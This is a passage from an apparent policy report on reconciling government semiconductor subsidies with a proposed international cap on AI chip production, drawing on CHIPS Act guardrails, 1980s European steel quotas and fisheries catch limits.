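Less reliance on Taiwan would also reduce the danger of suddenly losing most of the world's advanced chips. A war, blockade or earthquake could stop production there whether or not a cap existed. Carmakers, hospitals and armies would run short of chips, and governments would probably rush to build new fabs with little regard for an agreement on AI. A country with its own supply of permitted chips would have less reason to abandon the cap in such a crisis. This is a good argument for spreading out some production, but it justifies fabs that make chips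 for phones, cars and weapons more than extra capacity for AI chips.

### The subsidy race

Export controls and subsidies can reinforce each other. When the United States stops China from buying advanced chips and chipmaking machines, Chinese customers have to look for domestic suppliers, and Beijing has a stronger reason to subsidise those suppliers. China's new capacity then becomes an argument for subsidies in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea. As Chinese companies improve, Washington also has a reason to tighten the controls again.

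China started its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American restrictions of October 2022. But the fund's largest round came in 2024, and American controls on HBM gave CXMT a market that foreign suppliers could no longer serve. SMIC now earns 90.8% of its revenue in China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Industry observers cited by Ma call the move to domestic chips irreversible, whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. They were speaking to a state newspaper with an interest in presenting the controls as futile, but their view is plausible because few customers would want to depend again on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

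The evidence that rivalry also leads to subsidies is clearer in the American debate, where fear of China helped to pass the CHIPS Act and is now used to argue for a longer tax credit. Governments also subsidise chips in response to their allies, and European officials and American trade groups both cite other countries' subsidies.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose two blocs each add a fraction *r* of whatever the other has just added. An initial expansion of *A* then leads to a total of *A*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.2, the total is a quarter larger than the initial expansion, and if *r* is 0.5, it is twice as large. Nobody has measured *r* for chips. It is probably higher for mature fabs, which China can equip freely, than for leading-edge fabs, for which it cannot buy the machines.

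A cap that included China could slow the race by giving both sides less reason to fear falling behind. But the prospect of a cap could speed up the race for a time. If governments expected each country's allowance to be proportional to its capacity, they would have a reason to build as much as possible before signing.

### The supply chain pacts of 2026

International cooperation on chips is growing, but it aims to secure and expand supply. The main example is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes its goal as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls for shared efforts on "infrastructure, and incentives" and partnerships in computing power and semiconductors. It also asks members to protect private investment from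 "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices". It does not limit what members may build, so the complaint about overcapacity applies mainly to China.

Pax Silica grew quickly in 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and about two dozen countries had joined by August. At a summit in Washington in June, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced a further declaration on AI and said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" (quoted in IANS, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). In remarks at the Hudson Institute, he also presented Pax Silica as part of winning the AI race.

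On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration under the same initiative. The partners were Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten governments agreed to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure, reduce reliance on vulnerable suppliers and set up five working groups. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were also expected to sign.

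The money behind these pacts is still small. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million, less than 4% of TSMC's American grant, into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The pacts are therefore better evidence of what governments want than of new capacity.

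Some of this cooperation could later help enforce a cap. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the initiative's founders and Taiwan as a guest, so the group includes most of the places that make AI chips and the machines for them. The initiative encourages members to coordinate export controls. The State Department has also sought bids for a system in Panama that would use cryptography to verify cargo and AI to flag risky shipments. If the system works, officials could adapt it to track AI chips from factories to declared data centres.

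China, however, is outside the coalition, and MIRI's agreement would need it as a leader. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". Stanciuc's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) reported that in August Reuters obtained a draft American letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

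## Cases where governments subsidised capacity and limited output together

Governments have subsidised industries while limiting them, though not with AI chips. The United States pays chipmakers to build factories at home on condition that they barely expand in China. In the 1980s the European Community set steel production quotas while its member governments gave steelmakers tens of billions in aid. Many governments still subsidise the expansion of fishing fleets while limiting their catch.

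### The CHIPS Act guardrails

A company that accepts a CHIPS Act award agrees that for ten years it will not carry out a "material expansion" of its chipmaking in a country of concern. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the restriction matters mainly for China. The agreement also binds the rest of the company's corporate group, which generally means companies linked by at least 80% ownership.

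*Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (NIST, 2023) explains how the agency defined a material expansion. Its first draft counted new equipment as well as new buildings. Chipmakers objected that they upgrade machines regularly, and suggested counting cleanroom space instead. NIST agreed, because cleanroom space does not normally fluctuate as wafer production does, and is much easier to monitor. Under the final rule, an expansion is material if added space or an added production line raises a plant's capacity more than 5% above the level recorded in the company's agreement. NIST amended the definition in December 2023 to clarify that it covers entirely new plants.

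The limits are looser for legacy chips, which include logic chips of the 28-nanometre generation or older and some older types of memory. If a company's agreement records a capacity of 1 million wafers a year for a plant in China, the company could add the following over ten years.

| Type of project | Wafers a year the company could add |
|---|---|
| Existing plant for advanced chips | Up to 50,000 |
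| Existing plant for legacy chips | Just under 100,000 |
| New legacy plant, or a larger expansion of an old one | Any number, if at least 85% of output by value goes into final products used in a country of concern |

Some chipmakers wanted to lower the 85% threshold to 50% or 70%. NIST refused, partly because it did not want American money to support extra legacy chip production that could destabilise world markets. HBM cannot count as legacy because its stacked dies connect through vertical wires in the silicon, a method the rule classes as advanced. A plant that stacks HBM therefore falls under the 5% limit.

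A company must notify the Commerce Department before a significant expansion in China, even if it believes the project is exempt. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer certifies the notice, which describes the plant's products, process, and current and planned capacity. Officials have 90 days to reach an initial decision. If their final decision is to reject the project, the company has 45 days to certify that it has abandoned the expansion.

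A company that goes ahead anyway must repay its whole award with interest, unless officials accept a mitigation agreement. The Section 48D credit carries a similar condition. A company that breaks it must repay the whole credit, according to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer friendly provisions*. The condition lasts for ten years after the subsidised property enters service, but a company can avoid the penalty by withdrawing within 45 days of notice from the tax authorities, according to PwC's *Final regulations are issued on Section 48D credit*.

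The two ten-year periods can begin years apart. If a company received its award in 2024 and opens its fab in 2030, the condition on the grant runs until 2034 and the condition on the credit until 2040. Repaying the credit may also be the larger penalty, since the credit comes to $7 billion on a $20 billion fab.

A company weighing a breach would compare this repayment with the profit it expected from expanding in China. The repayment is the same whether the company exceeds the limit slightly or doubles its plant, so a company that decides to exceed it has little reason to keep the breach small. NIST expected a company that lost its award to keep its American fab running, because it would already have spent most of the money and promised the output to customers.

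The guardrails' effect is hard to measure. NIST predicted they would affect fewer than ten companies and produce at most ten notifications a year, which officials could review for about $110,000. As of July 2026 there was no public record of a company losing its award. This may mean the penalty deters companies, but export controls would have blocked many of the same expansions anyway.

For an AI chip cap, the most useful part of the guardrails is how they record capacity. Each company agrees on a baseline capacity with the government when it accepts the subsidy, which leaves less to dispute later. NIST thought it unlikely that a company could secretly expand a fab, because the work takes years and the trade press follows it closely. But the guardrails would not detect a fab that switched from phone processors to AI chips in the same building.

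### The Korean-owned fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix both have CHIPS Act awards and large memory fabs in China. Those fabs depend on American machines, so the US government can limit them through export licences as well as the Act's guardrails.

Licensing has become much stricter. In October 2023 the United States let the two companies import nearly all American equipment without individual licences, except extreme ultraviolet machines and some related technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Authorizations Expanded for Chinese Facilities of Korean Companies*. The Trump administration ended this arrangement on 31 December 2025. It said it would license what the companies needed to keep their existing fabs running, but did not intend to license more capacity or better technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export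 Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). The agency expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result, according to its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025).

Samsung and SK Hynix then received annual licences for 2026 (Reuters, *US clears Samsung, SK Hynix chip tool shipments to China for 2026*). The licences limit the quantity of equipment and exclude equipment for expansion or better technology, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. In early November, the government and SK Hynix were still negotiating the terms for 2027.

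It is unclear how strict the ban on upgrades is in practice. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks grow*, reported that both companies were spending more to upgrade their existing lines in China through 2027. NAND is the flash memory used in phones and data-centre storage drives. The companies may be using equipment from other countries or machines they already had, or the licences may permit more than the official policy suggests.

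The ban on expansion has had a clearer effect. SK Hynix wanted American machines to make more NAND in its partly empty cleanroom in Dalian. It planned to use the profits to help pay for two fabs in Marcy, New York, which its American subsidiary Solidigm would build for about $45 billion. Solidigm met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials seemed eager for the investment, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls in the same department, did not want China to get more American machines for expansion.

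Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December, with the licences still not granted, as reported in Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One source said a slowdown in the NAND market also contributed, and TrendForce expects NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027. The licences were therefore not the only reason, but this is still a rare case in which a government enforced a limit on chipmaking capacity and lost a large domestic investment it wanted.

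The dispute over Dalian could easily recur under a cap on AI chips, because the baseline set for a half-finished fab determines in advance how much of it the owner can use. SK Hynix maintained that it was not expanding because it would only install machines in an existing cleanroom, but the US government seemed to regard this as an expansion. Under the guardrails, a new production line there would probably count as an expansion if it raised capacity by more than 5%. However, officials can record a plant's planned capacity as its baseline if the company was still equipping it when it took the award.

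Annual licences also preserve a government's influence better than grants do, because SK Hynix needs American equipment for its Chinese fabs every year.

### European steel in the 1980s

European steelmakers expanded in the early 1970s for a boom that ended in 1974. By the early 1980s they were using less than 60% of their capacity. Governments kept many of them in business with public money, and each government hoped another country's mills would close first.

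The European Commission had unusual powers over this industry. Under the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community, it could declare a "manifest crisis" and set production quotas, provided that the member governments agreed. It did so in October 1980. Every quarter it took a company's reference output *R*, based on past production, and cut it by a rate *a* for each group of products, which gave a quota of

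*Q* = *R*(1 − *a*).

A company with a reference output of 1 million tonnes and a cut of 20% could make up to 800,000 tonnes. The Commission also limited how much of this the company could sell within the Community. It usually fined companies 75 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) for each tonne above the quota.

The quotas alone gave companies little reason to close mills, so the Commission used its control of state aid to press for closures. Under a code it adopted in August 1981, a government could subsidise a steelmaker only as part of a restructuring plan that reduced capacity and would make the company viable without further aid. Governments had to stop paying aid by the end of 1985. In June 1983 the Commission set the closures it wanted in return for aid at 26.7 million tonnes of annual hot-rolling capacity, about 16% of the Community's 1980 total. Germany was to close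 6.0 million tonnes, Italy 5.8 million and France 5.3 million.

European steelmakers had closed just over 30 million tonnes of capacity by 1986. Governments approved roughly 40 billion ECU of aid between 1980 and 1985, or about 1,300 ECU for each tonne closed. Much of the aid covered losses and old debts, so that figure is not the cost of the closures themselves. It is also unclear how many closures the aid caused. Demand had fallen so far that some mills would have shut anyway, and without aid the weakest companies might have failed sooner.

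Modern mills caused particular trouble. The German company Klöckner had invested heavily in its Bremen works and argued that its quota was too small to run them profitably. It repeatedly exceeded the quota, and its dispute with the Commission over the fines reached the European Court of Justice. In Naples, the Italian state modernised the Bagnoli steelworks in the early 1980s and closed it about a decade later, after which buyers shipped parts of the plant to Asia. If a cap took effect soon after a subsidised fab opened, its owner would be in much the same position as Klöckner, with a new plant and an allowance based on years in which it made little.

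In 1987 the Commission still thought that the Community had roughly 30 million tonnes too much capacity. It offered to extend the quotas if companies promised enough closures, and three independent experts asked the companies what they would give up. The companies offered too little, so the quotas lapsed in June 1988, before the surplus was gone. The quotas had probably made it easier to keep surplus mills by limiting competition. Despite the earlier aid deadline, governments agreed in December 1993, after another slump, to allow nearly 7 billion ECU of new aid, mostly to state-owned steelmakers, in return for closing about 5 million tonnes more capacity.

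Steel is the best precedent for making subsidies and limits work together, but it depended on conditions the chip industry lacks. The European Commission could veto aid and set quotas for every steelmaker in the European Community, while no single authority has such powers over chipmakers across the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China. Many steelmakers also had to accept the closures attached to aid because they would have gone bankrupt without it, whereas TSMC is profitable enough to refuse subsidies.

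### Fishing fleets and catch limits

Governments that want to protect a fish stock usually set a total allowable catch, the weight of fish that all boats together may land in a year. Many of them also subsidise fuel, new engines, harbours or boats. Sumaila and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Updated Estimates and Analysis of Global Fisheries Subsidies* that governments spent $35.4 billion on fisheries in 2018. About $22.2 billion of this went to subsidies that increase fishing capacity, and fuel support was the largest single type.

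The world has far more fishing capacity than it needs. *The Sunken Billions Revisited* (2017), a World Bank study, calculated that fleets would have to cut their fishing effort by about 44% to earn the most from the world's fish stocks over the long run. It put the profits lost to overfishing at $83 billion in 2012. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that about 35% of marine stocks were overfished, up from 10% in 1974.

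Overfishing has other causes besides subsidies. Where anyone may fish, each owner has a reason to buy a bigger boat even without public money, and many overfished stocks have no effective catch limit. Hilborn and colleagues (2020) found that stocks with scientific assessments, which supply about half of the world's catch, were increasing on average and did best where governments managed fishing intensively. A catch limit can therefore work despite surplus boats if the government sets it low enough and enforces it.

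In Alaska's halibut fishery, managers kept the catch roughly within its limit by shortening the season as more boats joined. By the early 1990s the fleet was catching most of its annual allowance in two or three openings of about a day each. For the rest of the year, owners could use their boats to fish for other species but not for halibut. In 1995 the government gave each owner a share of the catch instead, and the season grew to about eight months.

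Canada's northern cod fishery is the clearest example of a government weakening a limit to protect an industry it had supported. Canada took control of the waters off Newfoundland in 1977, and public support helped its fishing industry grow. Early in 1989, government scientists realised that they had greatly overestimated the stock. Their usual rule would have allowed a catch of about 125,000 tonnes that year, but the fisheries minister set the limit at 235,000 tonnes because a deeper cut would have put so many people out of work. The stock collapsed, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs when the government closed the fishery in 1992.

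European ministers have made smaller concessions of the same kind every year. *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) found that ministers set about seven in ten catch limits above the scientific advice between 2001 and 2015, though the excess shrank over time. These cases support the concern that surplus fabs would create pressure to raise a cap, but they don't prove that subsidies caused the pressure on catch limits, since an unsubsidised fleet would also have lobbied.

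Europe also tried to limit the size of its fleets. From the 1980s it set targets for their tonnage and engine power and paid owners to scrap boats, but until 2004 it also paid for new ones. It paid some owners to move boats to countries outside the EU, which reduced the European fleet but not the world's. In 2011 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the measures had failed to match the fleet to the available fish. It criticised the use of tonnage and engine power to measure capacity, because better sonar and nets let a boat catch more without an increase in either. Researchers commonly estimate that such improvements raise a boat's catching ability by 2–3% a year.

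The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect in September 2025, is the first worldwide attempt to restrict such subsidies. It bans subsidies for illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing, for fishing overfished stocks, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. A government may still subsidise fishing of an overfished stock if it has measures to rebuild that stock. The country that controls the waters, or the regional body responsible for them, decides whether a stock is overfished.

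The Agreement does not generally ban subsidies that enlarge fleets. Members were still negotiating over those when it took effect, more than twenty years after the talks began. The Agreement will lapse if members do not agree on fuller rules within four years, unless they decide to keep it. A similar agreement on chips would let governments subsidise leading-edge fabs freely until the world had made too many AI chips.

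### Who measured capacity, and what gave way

| Case | Who measured capacity | What happened to surplus plant | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and export licences | Companies reported it, and the Commerce Department checked and licensed machines | SK Hynix's cleanroom in Dalian stayed partly empty | The New York fabs |
| European steel | Companies reported it, and the Commission could inspect | Owners closed just over 30 million tonnes but kept a large surplus | Aid stopped for some years, and the quotas lapsed in 1988 |
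| Fisheries | Governments, mostly by tonnage and engine power | Owners kept fishing, went elsewhere or took payments to scrap boats | Often the catch limit |

The limits held best where the authority imposing them controlled something companies needed. The US government controls access to machines for the Dalian fab, and the Commission controlled aid that many steelmakers needed to survive. A fisheries minister has much less to withhold from someone who already owns a boat. A chip cap would resemble the Dalian case as long as fabs needed new machines or parts from member countries, but it would become more like the cod case once fabs could run without those supplies.

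Companies supplied most of the capacity figures for both steel and chips. They have an interest in overstating capacity when officials are setting a baseline and in understating it afterwards. Such misreporting is easier to prevent for a leading-edge fab than for a boat, because there are few such fabs and each needs machines that their makers can count.

The industries also differ in what else their surplus capacity can be used for. A steel mill could do little except make steel, so a quota left part of it idle. A fishing boat could move to another fishery, and often damaged that one too. A fab can make phone processors, which would not count against its owner's AI chip allowance, so a cap would cost the owner less than a quota cost a steelmaker.

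### How fast plant becomes obsolete

Steel mills and fishing boats can run for decades with occasional modernisation. Their surplus capacity lasts unless someone scraps it, which is why European governments had to pay so much and wait so long to reduce it. A leading-edge fab falls behind much sooner. TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020, at 3 nanometres in late 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025. At that pace, a fab that opened with the newest process in 2028 would be two or three generations behind by 2036 unless its owner paid for new machines.

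This should make a surplus of fabs shorter-lived than a surplus of steel mills. Owners would have less reason to keep an idle fab for ten years in the hope that a cap would end, and governments might not have to pay them to close it. But MIRI's proposed limits on process research would remove much of this advantage.

An obsolete fab can still be dangerous. It loses business because newer fabs offer more computing power for the same money, but a government breaking a cap would care less about cost. The 880,000 H100s a month in the earlier example would come from a 4-nanometre process that is no longer TSMC's newest.

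Better chip designs would weaken any limit counted in wafers, as better sonar weakened limits on the tonnage of fishing boats. On the earlier figures, the same wafers yield about 15% more computing power when made into B200s than into H100s, which are about two years older. That is a gain of roughly 7% a year with hardly any change in the manufacturing process. At that rate, computing power per wafer would roughly double in ten years, whereas a boat that improved by 2.5% a year would catch only about 28% more.

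## Ways to reconcile subsidies with a cap

MIRI's draft agreement sets no initial limit on AI chip output, but Article VI would let its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, set an annual cap. Scher and colleagues want any cap to leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion", while keeping members from building up enough capacity for a rapid breakout.

Replacing old chips would not take much capacity. If a fifth of the world's 52 million H100-equivalents failed each year, it would need about 10.4 million new ones to replace them. The example fab from the breakout calculation, which starts 20,000 wafers a month, could make about 10.6 million a year if it had enough memory and packaging. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have seven to ten times that fab's capacity. Under a limit of this kind, a government that subsidised one more such fab would have to use it for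 other chips, take AI chip orders from an existing fab, or leave part of it idle.

Suppose the fab would cost $20 billion and earn its owner a $7 billion tax credit. A government could try to reconcile this subsidy with a cap in at least six ways. Each breakout time below is the time from the end of the cap until chips from this fab have completed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A country that already had many AI chips could complete such a run much sooner.

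### Stop subsidising leading-edge fabs

The government could stop subsidising leading-edge fabs and either save the money or spend it on mature fabs. Michel has proposed letting the American tax credit expire, though for fiscal reasons rather than AI safety. The Congressional Research Service lists increasing support for mature fabs as an option for Congress. TSMC reportedly plans to make fewer mature chips as demand for leading-edge ones grows, and other large chipmakers have signalled the same. The supply of mature chips may therefore need more support than it did in 2022.

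Mature capacity is also cheaper. Germany is contributing €5 billion to a fab in Dresden that should process 40,000 wafers a month, twice as many as the example fab. To shift American support toward mature capacity, Congress would have to make the tax credit depend on the manufacturing process. China's tax rules already do this, although they favour newer processes.

If nobody built the leading-edge fab, a country without one would need about four to seven years to break out. But the company might build it anyway, at home or abroad. TSMC probably would, as long as AI companies are reserving its fabs before construction starts. A government that acted alone might then lose the fab to another country without reducing the world's capacity to make AI chips.

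Governments could reduce the conflict between subsidies and a cap by ending their subsidies together. Congress's Joint Economic Committee has warned that one country's subsidies can lead others to respond with their own, and a joint agreement would remove that reason to spend. It would most affect projects that depend on state support, such as Rapidus and the EU's planned AI chip factory, and would have little effect on fabs that customers are willing to pay for.

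A mature fab can also make it easier to build an advanced one later. In Kumamoto, for example, TSMC already had local partners, suppliers and training programmes when it planned its second fab. A government could reduce this risk by supporting a mature fab on the condition that the site makes only mature chips for a fixed period.

### Close old capacity for each new fab

Under a replacement rule, the new fab could open only after an equal amount of capacity had closed somewhere else. Nobody seems to have proposed this for chips, but the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is a precedent. Its members declared their capital ships and tonnage, and promised to notify one another when they replaced a ship.

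Officials would need to define "equal" for cases where a new fab replaces an older one. If the new fab's process gave 30% more computing power per wafer, its 20,000 wafers a month would provide as much computing power as 26,000 from the older fab. A rule that counted only wafers would let the world's capacity for AI chips grow with each exchange of this kind. Officials would also need to ensure that the closed fab's machines were destroyed or accounted for, or a buyer could use them to open another fab.

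TSMC could meet the rule by closing some of its own older lines. Rapidus has no old lines, so it would have to pay TSMC or Samsung to close some of theirs. This would be very expensive today, when chipmakers can sell everything they make, but cheaper if a cap left them with spare lines.

The subsidising country would gain a fab, jobs and a domestic supply of chips, while the place where the old fab closed would be worse off. If the subsidising country had no leading-edge fab before and used the new one for phone chips, its breakout time would fall to about 14 months. Taiwan would have grounds to object because it would probably lose the most capacity and has no reason to subsidise its own replacement.

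The rule would also spread the same capacity across more countries. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset" and would let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept future verification. Adding that condition to the replacement rule would help by letting TSMC move a line from Taiwan to Arizona, but not to a country that refused inspections.

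### Cap the memory or the packaging

Governments could leave logic fabs uncapped and cap the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging that AI chips need. The example fab could then make phone processors at full capacity without needing an allowance for each product. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests HBM as one of the first things to monitor, and CNAS wants stronger controls on HBM to prevent smuggling. Neither proposes capping HBM while leaving logic uncapped, so this design is only an illustration.

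The main attraction of capping high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is that inspectors would have only three large makers to watch, and those companies could use their wafers for ordinary memory instead, which phone and computer makers would welcome.

It is less clear whether the logic fabs could stay full. Deloitte's *Semiconductor Industry Outlook* argues that a fall in AI chip volumes probably would not leave fabs idle, because AI chips use only a small part of manufacturing capacity. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but not of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which mostly serve AI. The example fab would have to compete with those lines for phone customers.

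Deloitte expects some packaging and memory companies to suffer if AI chip volumes fall. Governments also subsidise these companies, including SK Hynix and Amkor in the United States and Micron in Japan. The cost of the cap would therefore move from one set of subsidised plants to another, and mostly to South Korea.

A cap counted in stacks of HBM would allow more computing power as chips improved. Replacing 10.4 million H100-equivalents a year with H200s, which have six stacks each, would take about 62 million stacks. The same number of stacks would be enough for 7.8 million B200s, which have the combined computing power of about 18 million H100s. Designers could also switch to other kinds of memory, which some AI chips already use. These chips are generally less suited to training the largest models, but a cap on HBM would give companies a strong reason to improve them. Governments could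 respond by also limiting the total computing power of chips without HBM, but they would then have to inspect logic fabs too.

Packaging would be a weaker place for a cap, because companies can expand it quickly. In 2024 and 2025, TSMC increased its monthly packaging capacity by about 2,300 wafers each month. At that pace, it could build the capacity the example fab needs, 29,000 wafers a month, in a little over a year. The fab would spend about the first five months processing wafers anyway, so the lack of packaging would add only about seven months to the 14-month breakout time. Other companies would probably be slower. Rebuilding HBM production could take longer still, but nobody has published an estimate.

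### Make inspection a condition of the subsidy

A government could also leave the number of AI chips unlimited and require subsidised fabs to let inspectors track them. Scher and colleagues would halt AI chip production at any facility that inspectors could not monitor, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the same rule among ways to enforce an AI agreement. Barnett suggests requiring chipmakers to include monitoring mechanisms in their chips. None of these proposals ties its requirements to subsidies, but a government could easily do so, since recipients already accept conditions in return for public money.

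The conditions could apply to both the factory and its products. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorised designs or stays below a maximum number of chips. Inspectors would also check that each new AI chip contains any required governance mechanisms. Barnett wants chips to work only if their location is verified, because a mechanism that the owner can switch off cannot show that the chip hasn't been moved.

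Chip designers are mostly responsible for these features, so a condition on TSMC's subsidy would have to bar TSMC from making AI chips that lack them. If Congress extended the tax credit to chip design, as the industry wants, it could require the features from Nvidia directly.

Inspections would require few people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs necessary for making AI chips. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The same arrangement at these fabs would require fewer than 40 people, though a large fab might need more than two. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect. A subsidy could cover the extra cost of building a fab that is easy to inspect, which is probably lower than the cost of modifying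 it later.

Chipmakers would worry about foreign inspectors seeing their process recipes. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside the other side's former missile plants and weighed or X-rayed large vehicles as they left. A similar arrangement might keep inspectors out of the most sensitive parts of a fab. But chips are harder than missiles to identify from the outside, so inspectors would probably also need access to the packaging plant.

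Under inspection, the fab could still make every product it was already permitted to make, including AI chips, so the subsidising government would keep everything it paid for. The main objection to this design is that the fab could therefore add 10.6 million H100-equivalents a year to the country's stock. If the government withdrew from the agreement, it could collect a month's output, install it and finish the training run in about five months, and inspectors could only report this.

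Inspections could start before a cap exists, and would make a later cap much easier to enforce. The CHIPS Act guardrails show that conditions on a subsidy can bind a company's whole corporate group. A similar clause could require TSMC to accept inspections in Taiwan in return for subsidies in Arizona. The clause would not bind a company that took no subsidies, and TSMC could afford to do without them.

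Inspecting known fabs would also become less useful as algorithms improved. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that if dangerous AI needed less computing power, agreements would have to cover simpler chips, which someone might be able to make in a small secret fab. It recommends tracking chipmaking equipment as well.

### Subsidise the building and hold back the machines

The government could pay for the fab's building, power and water supply while members of the agreement withheld the chipmaking machines. MIRI's draft already includes limits on equipment sales. Adding subsidies for buildings is an illustration of how the two policies could coexist, and nobody seems to have proposed it.

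Extreme ultraviolet machines are a good place to apply pressure. *AI Breakout Time*, the September 2026 proposal for a pause, puts ASML's production at about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. If the example fab needed ten, it would take a sixth of ASML's annual production, a purchase that would be hard to hide.

China's experience suggests that money cannot easily replace these machines. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) judges that after nearly a decade of heavy subsidies, China still cannot make advanced chips at scale. But SMIC has made 7-nanometre AI chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, so withholding them is more likely to slow a determined country than to stop it. Withholding them also requires allies to cooperate. FDD describes a bill in Congress that would give countries such as Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to show progress on tightening their own export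 controls, after which the United States would restrict equipment that uses American technology.

An empty building would give the country a breakout time of about three to five years, which meets the target of two to three years in *AI Breakout Time*. It would provide construction jobs but few permanent jobs and no chips. Few companies would want to own it, so taxpayers would probably have to cover most of the cost. The American tax credit applies to property that enters service, so an empty building might not qualify.

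The government would be paying mainly for a faster start in an emergency. If a war cut off Taiwan, the country could have its own leading-edge chips a year or two sooner than if it built a fab from scratch. But the same head start could also let it break out of the cap sooner. Other members would have to decide in advance whether to release machines in such a crisis, and how to confirm that the fab used them for permitted chips.

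Another possibility is to install the machines but keep a way to switch them off. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* points out that ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines already have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. The fab could make phone chips, and its machines could be switched off if its government broke the agreement. However, the switch would stop phone chips as well as AI chips, and a government might be reluctant to subsidise a fab that a foreign company could turn off. The government could also try to disconnect the switch before withdrawing from the agreement.

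### Pay owners to close or idle their fabs

Krueger's plan to dismantle the chip supply chain includes government buyouts for companies and payments, perhaps well above the market price, for people who hand over unaccounted-for chips. Buyouts would reduce breakout time more than a promise to make other products would. They would also give fab owners and their shareholders less reason to oppose a cap.

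The price depends on what the owner has to give up. Suppose the example fab has opened, and its owner expects future profits worth $21 billion today without a cap, or $14 billion if it makes only permitted chips. Paying the owner to stop making AI chips would cost about $7 billion. Paying to close the fab would cost about $21 billion, less whatever the government could recover from the site and equipment. Including the original tax credit, taxpayers would then have spent up to $28 billion on a closed fab.

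The law might require some of this compensation. Scher and colleagues note that the American government can seize private property for public purposes if it pays the owner. A company forced to close its fab would have a strong claim, probably stronger than that of a company that could still make phone chips.

A complete ban on AI chips would leave surplus 3-nanometre capacity equivalent to four to six of the example fabs. Buying them at their construction cost of $20 billion each would cost $80 billion to $120 billion, although TSMC would probably ask for much more. By comparison, CNAS reports that five large technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. A coalition of rich countries could afford the buyout if it thought the danger was serious.

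A larger problem is that companies might build fabs in the hope of selling them to the government. European fishing policy had a similar flaw when it paid for new boats while paying owners to scrap old ones. Governments could limit buyouts to fabs that existed before a certain date. They could also write the buyout price into the subsidy contract. After the tax credit, the example fab costs its owner $13 billion. If the contract let the government buy it for that amount less depreciation over ten years, the price would fall to $6.5 billion after five years. The owner would want something in return for this right, but this would probably cost the government less than negotiating a buyout in a crisis.

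An equipped but idle fab would have a breakout time of about one and a half to three years. Removing the machines and demolishing the building would raise this to about four to seven years. Inspectors could confirm demolition by satellite. Monitoring electricity, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also suggests, would work less well for an idle fab, because its cleanroom needs nearly as much power even when the fab isn't making wafers.

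Closing the fab would remove most of its jobs and its contribution to secure supply. Some skilled workers would also take their knowledge elsewhere. Krueger suggests that governments might have to watch former industry workers to prevent them from starting again in secret. This would be a serious intrusion even if it affected relatively few people.

### Which aims of the subsidies would survive

Governments subsidise chips for several reasons, and a cap would conflict with only some of them. One reason is to secure the supply of chips for cars, hospitals and weapons. A cap on AI chips is compatible with that goal and could even help by freeing leading-edge wafers and memory for other customers. But a fab provides this security only if it is running or can start quickly, so a buyout would remove most of it.

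Production can also move without growing in total. In September 2025, American officials were reportedly considering tariffs on companies that imported more chips than they made in the United States, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Weighs 1:1 Rule on Domestic vs. Imported Chips* (2025). A company that imported all of its 100 million chips could comply by moving half of that production to the United States, without making any more chips. Such a rule would suit a cap better than a target for new capacity would, though it would still move production away from other countries.

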